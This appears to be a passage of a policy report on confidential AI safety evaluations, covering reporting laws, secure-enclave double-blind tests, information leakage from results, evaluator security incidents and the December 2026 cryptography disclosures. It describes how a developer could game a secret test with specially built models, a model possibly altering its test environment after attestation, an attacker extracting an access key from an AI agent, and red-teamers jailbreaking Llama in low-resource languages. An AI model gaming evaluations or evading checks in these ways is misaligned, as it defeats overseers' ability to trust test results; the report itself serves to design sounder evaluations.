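In this hypothetical case, an American developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans to release a model in the United States and the EU on 1 April 2027. It has signed the EU's code and has an agreement with CAISI. On 1 February its testers find that the model can guide a trained biologist through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus, far better than a search engine can. The company's engineers already use the model to write software, and nobody has been hurt.

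| Who | Must the company tell them? |
|---|---|
| California and New York | In the next summary, if the finding affects an assessment of internal use |
| Illinois | The same, though this duty may start only in 2028 |
| The EU's AI Office | In the model report, by 1 April |
| CAISI and NNSA | Only if an agreement requires it |
| The NSA | No; the review under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber abilities |
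| UK AISI | Only if an agreement requires it |
| The public | In summary, when the company releases the model |

The finding is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because the model has not harmed anyone or deceived the company. The deadlines of 15 days, 72 hours and 24 hours therefore do not apply. It is also not a control incident under the October practices, because the model only did what the testers asked.

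The internal-use summaries are the most likely way for a state to learn of it before release. But the company might argue that the danger comes from outside users, and that engineers writing software pose no biological risk. That argument is weak if employees can use a version without safeguards, because an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it. The company should reassess the risk from internal use and include the result in the summary. If it sent its last summary on 31 January, California and New York may still not learn of it until the end of April, a month after the planned release.

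If the company cancels the release, it won't have to send the AI Office a model report or publish a summary. Giving the model to CAISI for testing does not count as deploying it under the state laws, so it would not require publication either. The finding might appear only in a few lines of a confidential summary, even if the company goes on using the model internally for years.

The company still can't mislead people about the finding. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If the company has claimed on its website that none of its models gives serious help with biological weapons, it should correct that claim. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing such risks when they tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about what they reasonably believe is a specific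 and substantial danger to the public.

The AI Office in Brussels therefore has the strongest legal claim to the finding, while the American experts who could best judge it will see it only if the company chooses to share it or a contract requires it to. The company should tell CAISI immediately, since CAISI can bring in specialists from the national laboratories. A federal law could remove this dependence on the company's goodwill and contracts by requiring developers to report serious findings about weapons to one federal agency within a few days, whether or not they plan to release the model.

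### Where US classification law blocks a report

Suppose CAISI arranges a classified test, and a national laboratory concludes that one of the model's answers matches a method from a secret programme. The company is not allowed to share this conclusion with the states or the AI Office. US rules require a recipient to have a clearance, a need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement. A job in a state emergency office or at the European Commission meets none of these conditions.

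Some state officials hold federal clearances, but a federal agency would still have to decide that a particular official needed this conclusion and share it through an approved channel. The US government would have to authorise disclosure to a foreign regulator. The United States and the EU have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, but it does not let a company send such information to the EU.

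The reporting laws mostly allow for national security secrecy. The EU's code accepts redactions that national security laws require. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In Illinois, an auditor's right to unredacted material can't override federal secrecy law, so an auditor without a clearance would have to work without the classified material.

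A developer should not use a classified test as an excuse to withhold everything. The general rules on classification cover information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. The company's own results from 1 February will therefore usually remain unclassified, and it can still report them. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design can be secret even if a private company worked it out by itself.

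The company may also reveal a secret by accident. If a draft report to the AI Office lists eleven dangerous answers and the company removes one after the laboratory's test, someone who has seen the draft could work out that the removed answer matched the secret method. Before the test, the company should agree with the laboratory on a sentence it may send to every regulator, such as "a government test led us to strengthen our biological safeguards". It should also ask the laboratory to review the unclassified report before sending it.

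## Protecting the secrets of both sides

A developer that may lawfully share evidence still has to work out how to do so safely. Testing a model means running the evaluator's questions on it, but the developer will rarely share the model's weights, and the evaluator is just as reluctant to share secret test questions, which could end up in a later model's training data.

Usually the evaluator takes the risk, sending its questions through the developer's online service and relying on a contract or a promise not to keep logs. The developer may make that promise sincerely and still fail to keep it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. The study covered public mathematics tests, so it shows how easily questions spread but is not evidence that developers break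 their promises.

### Five ways to arrange access

| Arrangement | Who must be trusted | What can leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | The developer, not to keep or train on the questions; the evaluator's staff and computers | Questions, through logs; the developer's secrets, through talk or a break-in | Lawyers and the evaluator's own security |
| Reading room at the developer | The developer, to show the right material; the visitor, to be discreet | What the visitor remembers; what the visitor was looking for | Travel, supervision and the visitor's time |
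| Cleared staff in a secure facility | The people with clearances and the agency that grants them | Classified facts, through hints to colleagues | Slow clearances and approved rooms |
| Model copied to a government network | The agency, to guard the weights and delete them afterwards | The weights | Secure computers, and a new copy for each version |
| Secure computing | The chip maker, the computer's host, and whoever checks the code | The agreed result, and anything a technical flaw exposes | Engineering and code review |

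A non-disclosure agreement lets the injured party sue after a leak but does not prevent one. It is also hard to enforce. If a model does suspiciously well on a secret test, the developer can say the model is simply good, and the evaluator would need the training data to prove otherwise.

A reading room keeps documents on the developer's premises. In the closest published case, which involved systems instead of documents, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Visitors can learn a lot this way, but the host can see what they examine. Illinois law lets companies limit auditors' notes and copying. Such limits make mistakes more likely, because an auditor who can't keep a copy of a table can't recheck it later.

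Classified questions can't legally go to the company, so putting a copy of the model on a government network is probably the only practical choice for them. Secure computing suits tests that are sensitive but unclassified. It can't replace reading rooms and interviews, because an auditor also needs to read a company's records and talk to its engineers.

### How a secure-enclave evaluation works

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner and administrators can't read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

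Both parties also need to know which program will handle their data. The chip therefore produces an *attestation*, a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Different software would give a different fingerprint. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, which anyone can use to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. Ideally, each party builds the same software from its public source code and confirms that the fingerprints match.

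Trask and colleagues describe an evaluation that runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. This gives the renter one special power, to switch the enclave off.
2. Each party requests an attestation and checks it. The request includes a number the party has just chosen, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
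3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model or invented questions in the right format. The other party uses it to write and try out code.
4. Each party uploads its real material and its code through an encrypted connection.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out passages that contain trade secrets, and a program then checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
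6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.
7. The renter shuts the enclave down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The code review in step 5 matters most, because the enclave will run whatever the parties approve. If an evaluator approves code that copies the questions into the result, the encryption won't prevent the leak.

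### What the pilots tested

The non-profit OpenMined ran a first trial in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the secrets. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of this, and people spent the rest, about 96% of the time, on preparation and approval. The trial left the model's architecture fully visible, which a developer would be unlikely to accept for a secret model.

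A second pilot, announced in August 2026, involved real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing non-profit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The prompts covered topics including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses.

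Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says the parties can verify cryptographically that both sides' secrets stay private. Trask and colleagues, who also took part in the pilot, are more cautious in their technical report. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

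Google therefore owned the model, hosted the enclave and helped to check that the enclave was genuine. Even an evaluator who distrusted Google would have had to rely on it heavily. The arrangement is still better than a contract alone, because prompts can't simply end up in an ordinary log and then in training data. It protects well against accidents but less well against a developer determined to cheat. It would be more convincing if a cloud company with no stake in the model hosted the enclave and an independent service handled attestation.

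Enclaves have technical weaknesses too. Attackers have broken earlier enclaves with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. The 2024 team warned that larger clusters of chips could leak information about a model through the timing of messages between chips. This risk did not arise in the 2026 pilot because it used a small model on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many chips.

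Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make cyber tests safer, because a model that altered its test environment would change the fingerprint and stop the test. This might not work, since the chip takes the fingerprint as software loads, and a model might make its changes afterwards.

The enclave itself adds less than 5% to the computing cost, according to an Nvidia figure used in both pilots. Legal agreements and code review take much more effort. Developing the software is also expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 from the funder Open Philanthropy.

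CAISI began its own work with OpenMined on 27 March 2026, when it signed a research agreement on evaluations in which the data, model or test must stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) mentions national security as one possible reason for confidentiality, but its examples of what the research might help measure are effects on the workforce and productivity. It reports no results. If the work succeeds, CAISI could run an unclassified chemistry test on a company's model without showing the company the questions or obtaining the model's weights. Classified questions would presumably still need computers approved for classified work.

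### NIST's testbed with sequestered data

The two sides can also give their secrets to a third party they both trust. NIST launched such a service, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on data that the developers never see. NIST (2026) plans four phases, growing from a few tests to hundreds, and will publish a leaderboard that names each model.

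This is simpler than an enclave because nobody has to inspect anyone else's code, but both sides have to trust NIST's staff and computers. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submissions as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for material that is sensitive but not classified. But the road map's list of features for the finished system includes enough security for such data, so a company thinking of submitting a secret model should ask which protections are already in place.

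According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three AITE tests cover the control of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices (641 trials), the curation of human genome data (10,000 trials), and the recognition of emergencies in images (3,000 trials). None of them involves weapons or hacking, and AITE launched with results from only one model. AITE could become a useful template for security tests, but NIST would have to reconsider the public leaderboard, since attackers could use some of the scores to choose a model.

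### What a test result gives away

Even a perfectly secure test leaks a little information, because its result must be released. We can measure the maximum leak in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a secret test has 200 questions and the evaluator marks each answer right or wrong, releasing all the marks leaks at most 200 bits.

| What the developer receives | Possible results | Most it can reveal | What the developer can do with it |
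|---|---|---|---|
| A mark for every question | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits | Find clusters of failures, if it also learns what the questions are about |
| A score for each of ten topics, with 20 questions each | 21¹⁰ | About 43.9 bits | See which topic needs stronger safeguards |
| A total score | 201 | About 7.7 bits | See whether a repair helped overall |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | Decide whether to release the model |

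A total score has 201 possible values, from 0 to 200, so it carries at most about 7.65 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 201. Predictable results carry less information. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each question right, the 200 individual marks carry only about 57 bits, compared with a maximum of 200.

A developer who is told only that its model failed question 57 doesn't learn what the question was. But a dishonest developer could learn more by submitting specially built models. If a version that refuses everything except questions about uranium enrichment answers 12 questions correctly, at least 12 of the questions are probably about enrichment. The developer could repeat this for other topics.

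Coarse results therefore offer little protection if the developer can take the test as often as it likes. Twenty-seven total scores could reveal up to 207 bits (27 × 7.65), more than one full set of marks. That many attempts is realistic, since Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best. An evaluator with a secret test should limit the number of attempts and replace some questions between them.

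The number of bits also doesn't measure how dangerous they are. A yes or no to "Does this answer match the classified design?" is only one bit, but it may be the most closely guarded fact in the test.

Less detailed results make it harder to repair the model. Suppose a model passes if it gives at most 40 dangerous correct answers. It gives 60 at first, then 45 after the developer improves the safeguards. A developer who sees only "fail" both times might abandon a repair that the totals would show is working. Even the totals would not show whether the remaining 45 answers were all about the same topic.

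An evaluator can help a developer fix a model without revealing the secret test questions by supplying practice questions that resemble them but contain nothing sensitive. Anthropic did something similar when it wrote prompts modelled on NNSA's examples. The developer uses the practice questions to fix the model, then the evaluator reruns the secret test and returns only a coarse result. If the model does well on the practice questions but keeps failing the secret test, the practice questions probably leave out something important, and the evaluator should improve them.

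### METR's rules for confidential information

If an evaluator leaks confidential information, it is often through ordinary conversation or a poorly configured computer. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (February 2026) explains how the organisation tries to prevent both kinds of leak.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels. Only the researchers who work on an unreleased model know which company made it, what it can do, or when METR is testing it. They use an animal codename such as "playful-panda" for the model, even when both people in a conversation know what it is. Only they can send the model prompts and read its answers, and they keep the code for that evaluation in a separate, restricted copy.

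New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them about calendar entries shown on screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting in public prediction markets on things they may know from work. It also tells them not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model. If a researcher says no when asked about company A but declines to answer about company B, the listener can guess that METR is working with B.

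METR also limits what staff may say about developers. They may report a specific public finding, but should avoid sweeping claims, such as saying that no company is close to a certain ability, because listeners may assume the claim rests on inside knowledge. This protects the companies' secrets, but it means the people who know most about frontier models can't freely correct misleading claims in public debate.

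The policy looks sensible, but METR had two security incidents within three months of publishing it. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers found a web application that a researcher had put on a personal cloud server. A flaw had silently disabled the application's login. The attackers asked an AI agent on the server for its access key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own evaluations use so much computing.

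In May, attackers who seemed to want access to frontier models probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to hold no sensitive data but contained some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes nobody took the sensitive material, and says the attackers made only a cursory attempt on the exposed system.

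Separating staff worked in the first incident, since the researcher had no access to confidential models and the stolen key worked only for public ones. It would not have helped in the second, because the sensitive data was in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems. A developer choosing an evaluator should ask about such incidents as well as written policies, and should worry more about an evaluator that has never looked for incidents than about one that has found some.

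### Freedom of information requests

Once a company gives a document to a US federal agency, anyone can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should therefore mark its documents as confidential and get that assurance in writing before sending them.

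This exemption probably covers model architectures, training methods and unpublished test logs. It fits the government's own conclusions less well, because an agency reaches those by testing the model instead of obtaining them from the company. Other exemptions may apply, including those for classified information and internal deliberations. But a company shouldn't assume that an embarrassing evaluation will stay private if it contains no classified facts. This benefits the public, because trade-secret law exists to protect a company's commercial interests and not its reputation for safety.

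### Nuclear secrets that a model works out for itself

Most information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but some nuclear information is "born secret". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of nuclear material for them, or on the use of such material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. New information that fits this definition is presumed classified until the Department of Energy decides otherwise.

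Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this rule could apply to an AI model's answers, even if the model only combined public facts. They rely mainly on a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger came from putting certain concepts together for the first time, and a judge temporarily blocked publication.

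The comparison is reasonable because a language model is good at putting scattered facts together. But it rests on a preliminary ruling by one trial court. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

The regulations also protect private parties. If somebody generates information in the United States without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally decide in writing whether it is Restricted Data. The department must then announce that it has made a decision, though it needn't give details, according to FindLaw's *Can information generated by private entities*. The department has rarely used this power. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, identified two cases, both concerning ways to enrich uranium with lasers.

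It is unclear how the presumption of secrecy and the need for a written decision apply together when a chatbot produces the information. The definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention accuracy, so it might cover a design that wouldn't work. Criminal penalties for sharing Restricted Data require an intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. A tester who accidentally gets such information from a chatbot is therefore unlikely to have committed a crime.

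Suppose a tester at a company gets a detailed and apparently new description of a bomb component from a model. Asking a physicist whether it is right, the natural next step, could itself be an unlawful disclosure if the physicist has no clearance. The company should stop that line of questioning, restrict access to the log, and ask the Department of Energy's Office of Classification for instructions without including the description.

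Open-weight models raise a harder problem. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone can extract nuclear secrets from a model's published weights, the weights might be Restricted Data. No court has ruled on this. They also argue that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could help show that it had "reason to believe" its model was dangerous. If courts agreed, companies would have an incentive to stay quiet about risks they should report. Clear guidance from the department, including protection for developers who report promptly, would reduce that incentive.

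### When the government's copy becomes a target

Each added copy of a secret gives thieves another chance to steal it. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems if those systems come to hold both sensitive model details and information about cyber threats. One such system might contain several companies' weights, working jailbreaks, and unpatched software flaws, all of which a spy service could steal in one break-in.

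In a hypothetical example, six developers each have a 2% chance a year of having a secret stolen, and each gives a copy to a government store that also has a 2% chance a year of being broken into. If the risks are independent, each developer's risk rises to almost 4%. A single break-in at the store would also expose all six secrets. The government may guard its store better than a company could, but the store is a more valuable target, so more capable attackers will try to get in.

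Collecting some of this material centrally has benefits. An agency that sees the same weakness in three companies' models can warn other companies, and the Treasury's clearinghouse can coordinate the repair of software flaws. But a list of unrepaired flaws is especially risky to store on an underfunded system, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

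Agencies can reduce the danger by holding fewer secrets. When the assessment allows it, they can test a model on the developer's computers or in a secure enclave, and record their conclusions without keeping the weights. When they need a copy, they should agree on a deletion date with the developer and confirm the deletion in writing. They can delete the technical details of a software flaw once users have installed the fix, and store each company's secrets separately so that one stolen password doesn't expose them all.

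If an agency deletes both the model and the logs, nobody can investigate a disputed result later. Instead, the developer could keep the exact version of the model that the agency tested, while the agency keeps its questions and a fingerprint of that version. Together they could repeat the test, and a thief who broke into only one of them would not get both the model and the questions.

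## What to tell the public after a confidential assessment

After a confidential assessment, the developer or agency has to decide what to tell people who will never see the evidence. Some of them still have to act on the result, for example when a hospital chooses software or a legislator votes on a bill. The developer or agency has five main options, ranging from saying nothing to releasing an outside reviewer's opinion.

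### Five forms of public statement

Outsiders can learn a lot from a developer's silence, but only if they know that an assessment took place. For example, readers might think there is a 20% chance that a test went badly, and that the developer would publish 90% of good results but only 30% of bad ones. If the developer publishes nothing, they should raise their estimate of a bad result to about 64%, because an unpublished bad result (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14) is more likely than an unpublished good one (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). A developer can avoid this suspicion by promising before the test to publish something whatever the result.

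A statement that testing took place is slightly more informative. When NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, readers learned that developers had given CAISI access, but not how any model had performed. Readers may mistake "tested by the government" for approval. The developer can make this mistake less likely by naming the tester, the dates, the model version and the risks covered, which seldom reveals anything sensitive.

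Agencies sometimes publish a conclusion without evidence. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI hacking abilities would be broadly available within the year. CyberScoop reported that the agencies cited no secret sources. Readers could judge the warning only by how often these agencies had been right before and whether they would have issued it on weaker evidence. Readers can eventually check it, though, because it gave a deadline.

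A redacted report lets readers follow most of the argument, but its value depends on how carefully the developer removes material. For example, a biological assessment might include the sentence "Three of the four experts judged that the model's advice on step 6 would save a trained biologist about two months." A careful editor would replace "step 6" with "[one step, withheld because naming it would help an attacker]" rather than delete the whole sentence. Readers would still learn that one expert disagreed and how much help the others thought the model gave.

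The developer should give a reason for each redaction, because a general note that the report omits "sensitive information" could cover both dangerous details about a pathogen and facts that would embarrass the developer. Four labels would probably be enough: classified, dangerous, commercially sensitive and personal. The developer should also show roughly how much it removed. Staff should delete the redacted text from the file, since readers can sometimes copy text from under a black box.

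The most informative way to publish a redacted report is to include an outside reviewer's opinion on whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. METR has given such opinions on Anthropic's reports. The reviewer should also say whether the redactions are justified, which is a separate question because a justified redaction can still hide something that weakens the argument. The opinion can't cover evidence that the developer also left out of the unredacted version, and a reviewer without a clearance can't give an opinion on classified passages.

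### The halt to CAISI's public reports

CAISI used to publish some of its findings on AI models. On 30 June 2026, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) made public a letter asking the administration to let it do so again. In the letter, dated 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, refers to reports that somebody had directed CAISI to stop, but he doesn't say who. He cites a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", which points to the White House and gives a broad reason.

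Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Cairncross's office reportedly led much of the drafting of Executive Order 14409, which created the classified cyber review, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Trump had signed the order a week before the article appeared.

Budd argues that published findings help later researchers and the companies that build tests. He also points to CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek, the latest from May 2026, which helped American businesses avoid models with security weaknesses. He accepts some secrecy. He praises the NSA's expertise, supports its work with CAISI, and asks for publication only "to the extent possible".

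The halt is easiest to justify for cyber tests. If CAISI published detailed results while the NSA kept its benchmark secret, a reader might work out which abilities the benchmark measures or which models are close to the threshold. Reports on weaknesses in American models could also help foreign hackers. But these are reasons to remove passages or delay some reports, and they hardly apply to DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test.

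The reports Budd singles out are about Chinese models. If CAISI resumed only those, readers would learn that a Chinese model had a fault but not whether American models shared it.

The Associated Press later described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. Some of its work has reached the public through Scale AI's DualChem chemistry test, but partners choose what they publish. UK AISI continued to publish findings on named models, so an institute can evidently test models in confidence and also report publicly.

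### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Late in 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption. One company published its results in full. The US government announced that other discoveries existed and withheld nearly everything about them. The two disclosures came within three days of each other, so they make a good comparison.

Much of the internet's encryption relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both, though nobody has built one yet. Governments and companies are therefore moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems that are hard to solve about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

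On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results found by unreleased Claude models. It had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published the reviewers' opinion, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the same day. Several of the group's members had received the results on 16 November.

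The main result was a new quantum attack on the kind of problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. The attack's advantage appears as the degree *n*, a number in the design, grows. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security. The group found that even against the smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Existing attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible. The group therefore advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards.

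This is close to what a reviewer's statement should look like. The group explained what it had seen, gave its reasons and called its assessment "initial". It also expected the attack to improve soon, and left open whether improvements would ever threaten real systems. Readers could check the argument against the papers. Some doubt remained about the proofs because, as Martin (2026) points out in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, no independent human mathematicians had checked them. Software had verified the proofs, but only AI models had checked whether the formal statements it verified matched the claims in the papers.

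In the two weeks before publication, false rumours spread that someone had broken RSA. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy, publicly assured people that the result did not affect Bitcoin. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* quoted Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, who saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long".

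Murray is a little harsh, since two weeks is not long for checking new mathematics. Kobeissi's complaint is stronger. Anthropic could have published one sentence when the rumours began, such as "we will soon release a theoretical result that does not affect RSA". But once a company issues such denials, people start to treat its silence as a confession. If it denies a false rumour in November and declines to comment on a true one in December, it has confirmed the second. Anthropic may also have known about the other discoveries, in which case it could safely have commented only on its own papers.

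On 2 December, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a joint statement that AI companies had told the government about new findings that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems" now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies had assessed the findings with the companies and judged that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". According to The Paypers, the agencies did not name the systems or give timelines or technical requirements.

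The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies endorsed the government's guidance, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details. He called the briefing completely separate from Anthropic's papers, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*.

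| Audience | What they received |
|---|---|
| US government | Anthropic's draft papers and the undisclosed discoveries |
| Cloudflare, and perhaps other companies | A briefing on the undisclosed discoveries |
| Several outside cryptographers | Anthropic's draft papers, two weeks early |
| Everyone else | Anthropic's final papers; the agencies' conclusion and advice |

### What the public could act on

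The NSA asked operators to list where they use vulnerable encryption, require the new standards in purchases, and plan to replace hardware where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. It prioritized the signatures that protect a device's built-in software, because these can be impossible to update after purchase. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately.

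Ordinary companies got a general call to act, with less detail. Prince told them to treat anything that relies on RSA or elliptic curves as affected, and Cloudflare moved its own deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027. Ordinary users could do little except install updates. Many already had some protection without knowing it, since about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network uses ML-KEM.

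The agencies had good reason to warn the public before all the weak encryption was replaced. A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks, but replacing weak encryption across government takes years. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the White House budget office's June timetable runs to 2035 for the least urgent systems. Spies are also collecting encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. Every month of delay adds to what they could eventually read, so a vague warning was better than waiting for a complete fix.

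### What the public could not check

Outsiders could not tell which systems the discoveries affect, whether an attack needs a quantum computer, or how much it would cost. The phrase "impact the security" could describe a discovery that cuts the work needed to break a system from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁰. That attack would be 256 times faster, but it would still take more than 40 billion years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. The phrase could also describe a discovery that lets a criminal with a rented server read bank traffic.

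Some readers assumed the worst. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributes to the NSA a claim it had not made. The article notes that no AI company has publicly announced such a breakthrough.

The two official statements also seemed to conflict. The NSA's release described a "significant threat", and Reuters could not reconcile this with the joint statement, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026). A careful reader can partly reconcile them. The NSA applied the phrase to the discoveries together with existing concerns about quantum computers, so the discoveries alone might be less serious. And a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few systems, or become widespread in some years. Officials may have chosen the words for this reason, but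 most readers will have taken them to mean that there was no immediate threat. The agencies should have said which they meant.

With so little information, outsiders tried to infer the reason for the NSA's advice from the advice itself. The investor Nic Carter offered two explanations: a faster way for ordinary computers to break the mathematics behind RSA and elliptic curves, or worry about Anthropic's lattice result. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the NSA was still recommending lattice-based standards. That makes the second explanation unlikely, and Prince's remarks fit the first better. But the NSA already wanted everyone to abandon RSA because of quantum computers, so its advice can't confirm either explanation.

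Any public advice reveals something about the evidence behind it. Before publishing, an agency should ask a competent outsider to guess the secret from the draft. If the outsider can narrow it down to one or two possibilities, withholding it may no longer protect much, and the agency should consider announcing it properly.

On 3 December NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a statement that named no algorithms and gave no technical details. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that the people who know more are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. CNA reported that the White House met on 3 December with companies that had signed its AI safety accord, and that they repeated the government's assessment. The systems had still not been named by 4 December.

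Keeping the method secret seems justified because there was no quick fix, but withholding everything else is harder to defend. Prince told the public which families of encryption to treat as affected. Unless he revealed too much, the agencies could have published the same information. They could also have given a date for their next update.

Officials would have done better to brief a few members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which had just published a clear opinion on Anthropic's work. Those members could then have published a short opinion on whether the evidence supports "no immediate and widespread threat" and whether the advice goes far enough, without naming any algorithm. This would have been worth more than the eight companies' endorsement, because the companies addressed only the advice and some of them had made the discoveries.

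Congress can also check a confidential assessment. Hours before Anthropic published, two House Democrats asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies. A briefing would let elected officials question the assessment, though few of them could judge the mathematics without expert staff.

The public also needs to hear about attacks that failed. The review group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Without these details, the public can't tell whether "our model did not break RSA" describes an afternoon's work or a year's. OpenAI may be moving away from such testing. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a breakthrough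 could "melt the internet". The fear is understandable, but a company that stops testing can't reassure anyone, and other people with capable models may continue.

### Secrecy that protects an institution

In the encryption case, officials could at least point to a danger to the public. NIST withheld an earlier study for reasons that seem more political. For that study, NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company, had around 40 AI researchers attack AI systems for two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a Synthesia tool that generates video avatars.

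The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. For instance, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The participants also found that some categories in NIST's own framework for AI risks were too vague to use.

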